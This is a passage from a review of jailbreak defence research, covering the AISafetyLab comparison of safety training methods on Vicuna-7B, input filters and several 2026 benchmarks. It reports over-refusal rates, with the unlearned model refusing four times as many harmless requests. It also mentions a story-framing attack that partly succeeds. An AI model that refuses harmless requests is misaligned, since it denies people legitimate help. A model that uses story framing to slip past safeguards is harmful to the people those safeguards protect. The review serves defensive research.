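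Leo Schwinn helped to write the comparison, the case for shared code, the toolbox and the audit of judges. A replication by another group would therefore be valuable, though this overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and the audit is unusually frank about a judge that the group itself uses.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, did train several defences in one codebase. They applied three training methods to Vicuna-7B with about 1,000 examples each, then tested the models with 13 attacks on 50 harmful requests. None of the three is adversarial training:

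| Training | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Unlearning harmful answers | 14.8% | 20.0% |

The model trained with unlearning was by far the most robust, but it refused almost four times as many harmless requests as the original model. One attack, which asks for harmful content inside a story, still had a measured success rate of 40% against it. That figure is too high, because Zhang and colleagues found that the answers were often pure fiction or just repeated the question.

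They also tested defences that need no retraining. A filter that screened requests before they reached the model stopped every attack without increasing over-refusal. An attack designed to get past the filter might do much better. Future comparisons should still include such a filter, because adversarial training is worth doing only if it adds protection beyond what defences without retraining provide.

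More recent benchmarks focus on testing. *SoK* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft, compares 13 attacks and five defences in a common framework that measures more than attack success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies the whole evaluation procedure, so that a change in score is more likely to come from the system being tested than from differences in testing.

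*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and the models' ranking depended on how success was measured. The best of the four defences it tested was a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, but that result comes from two models and a simple rule-based judge.
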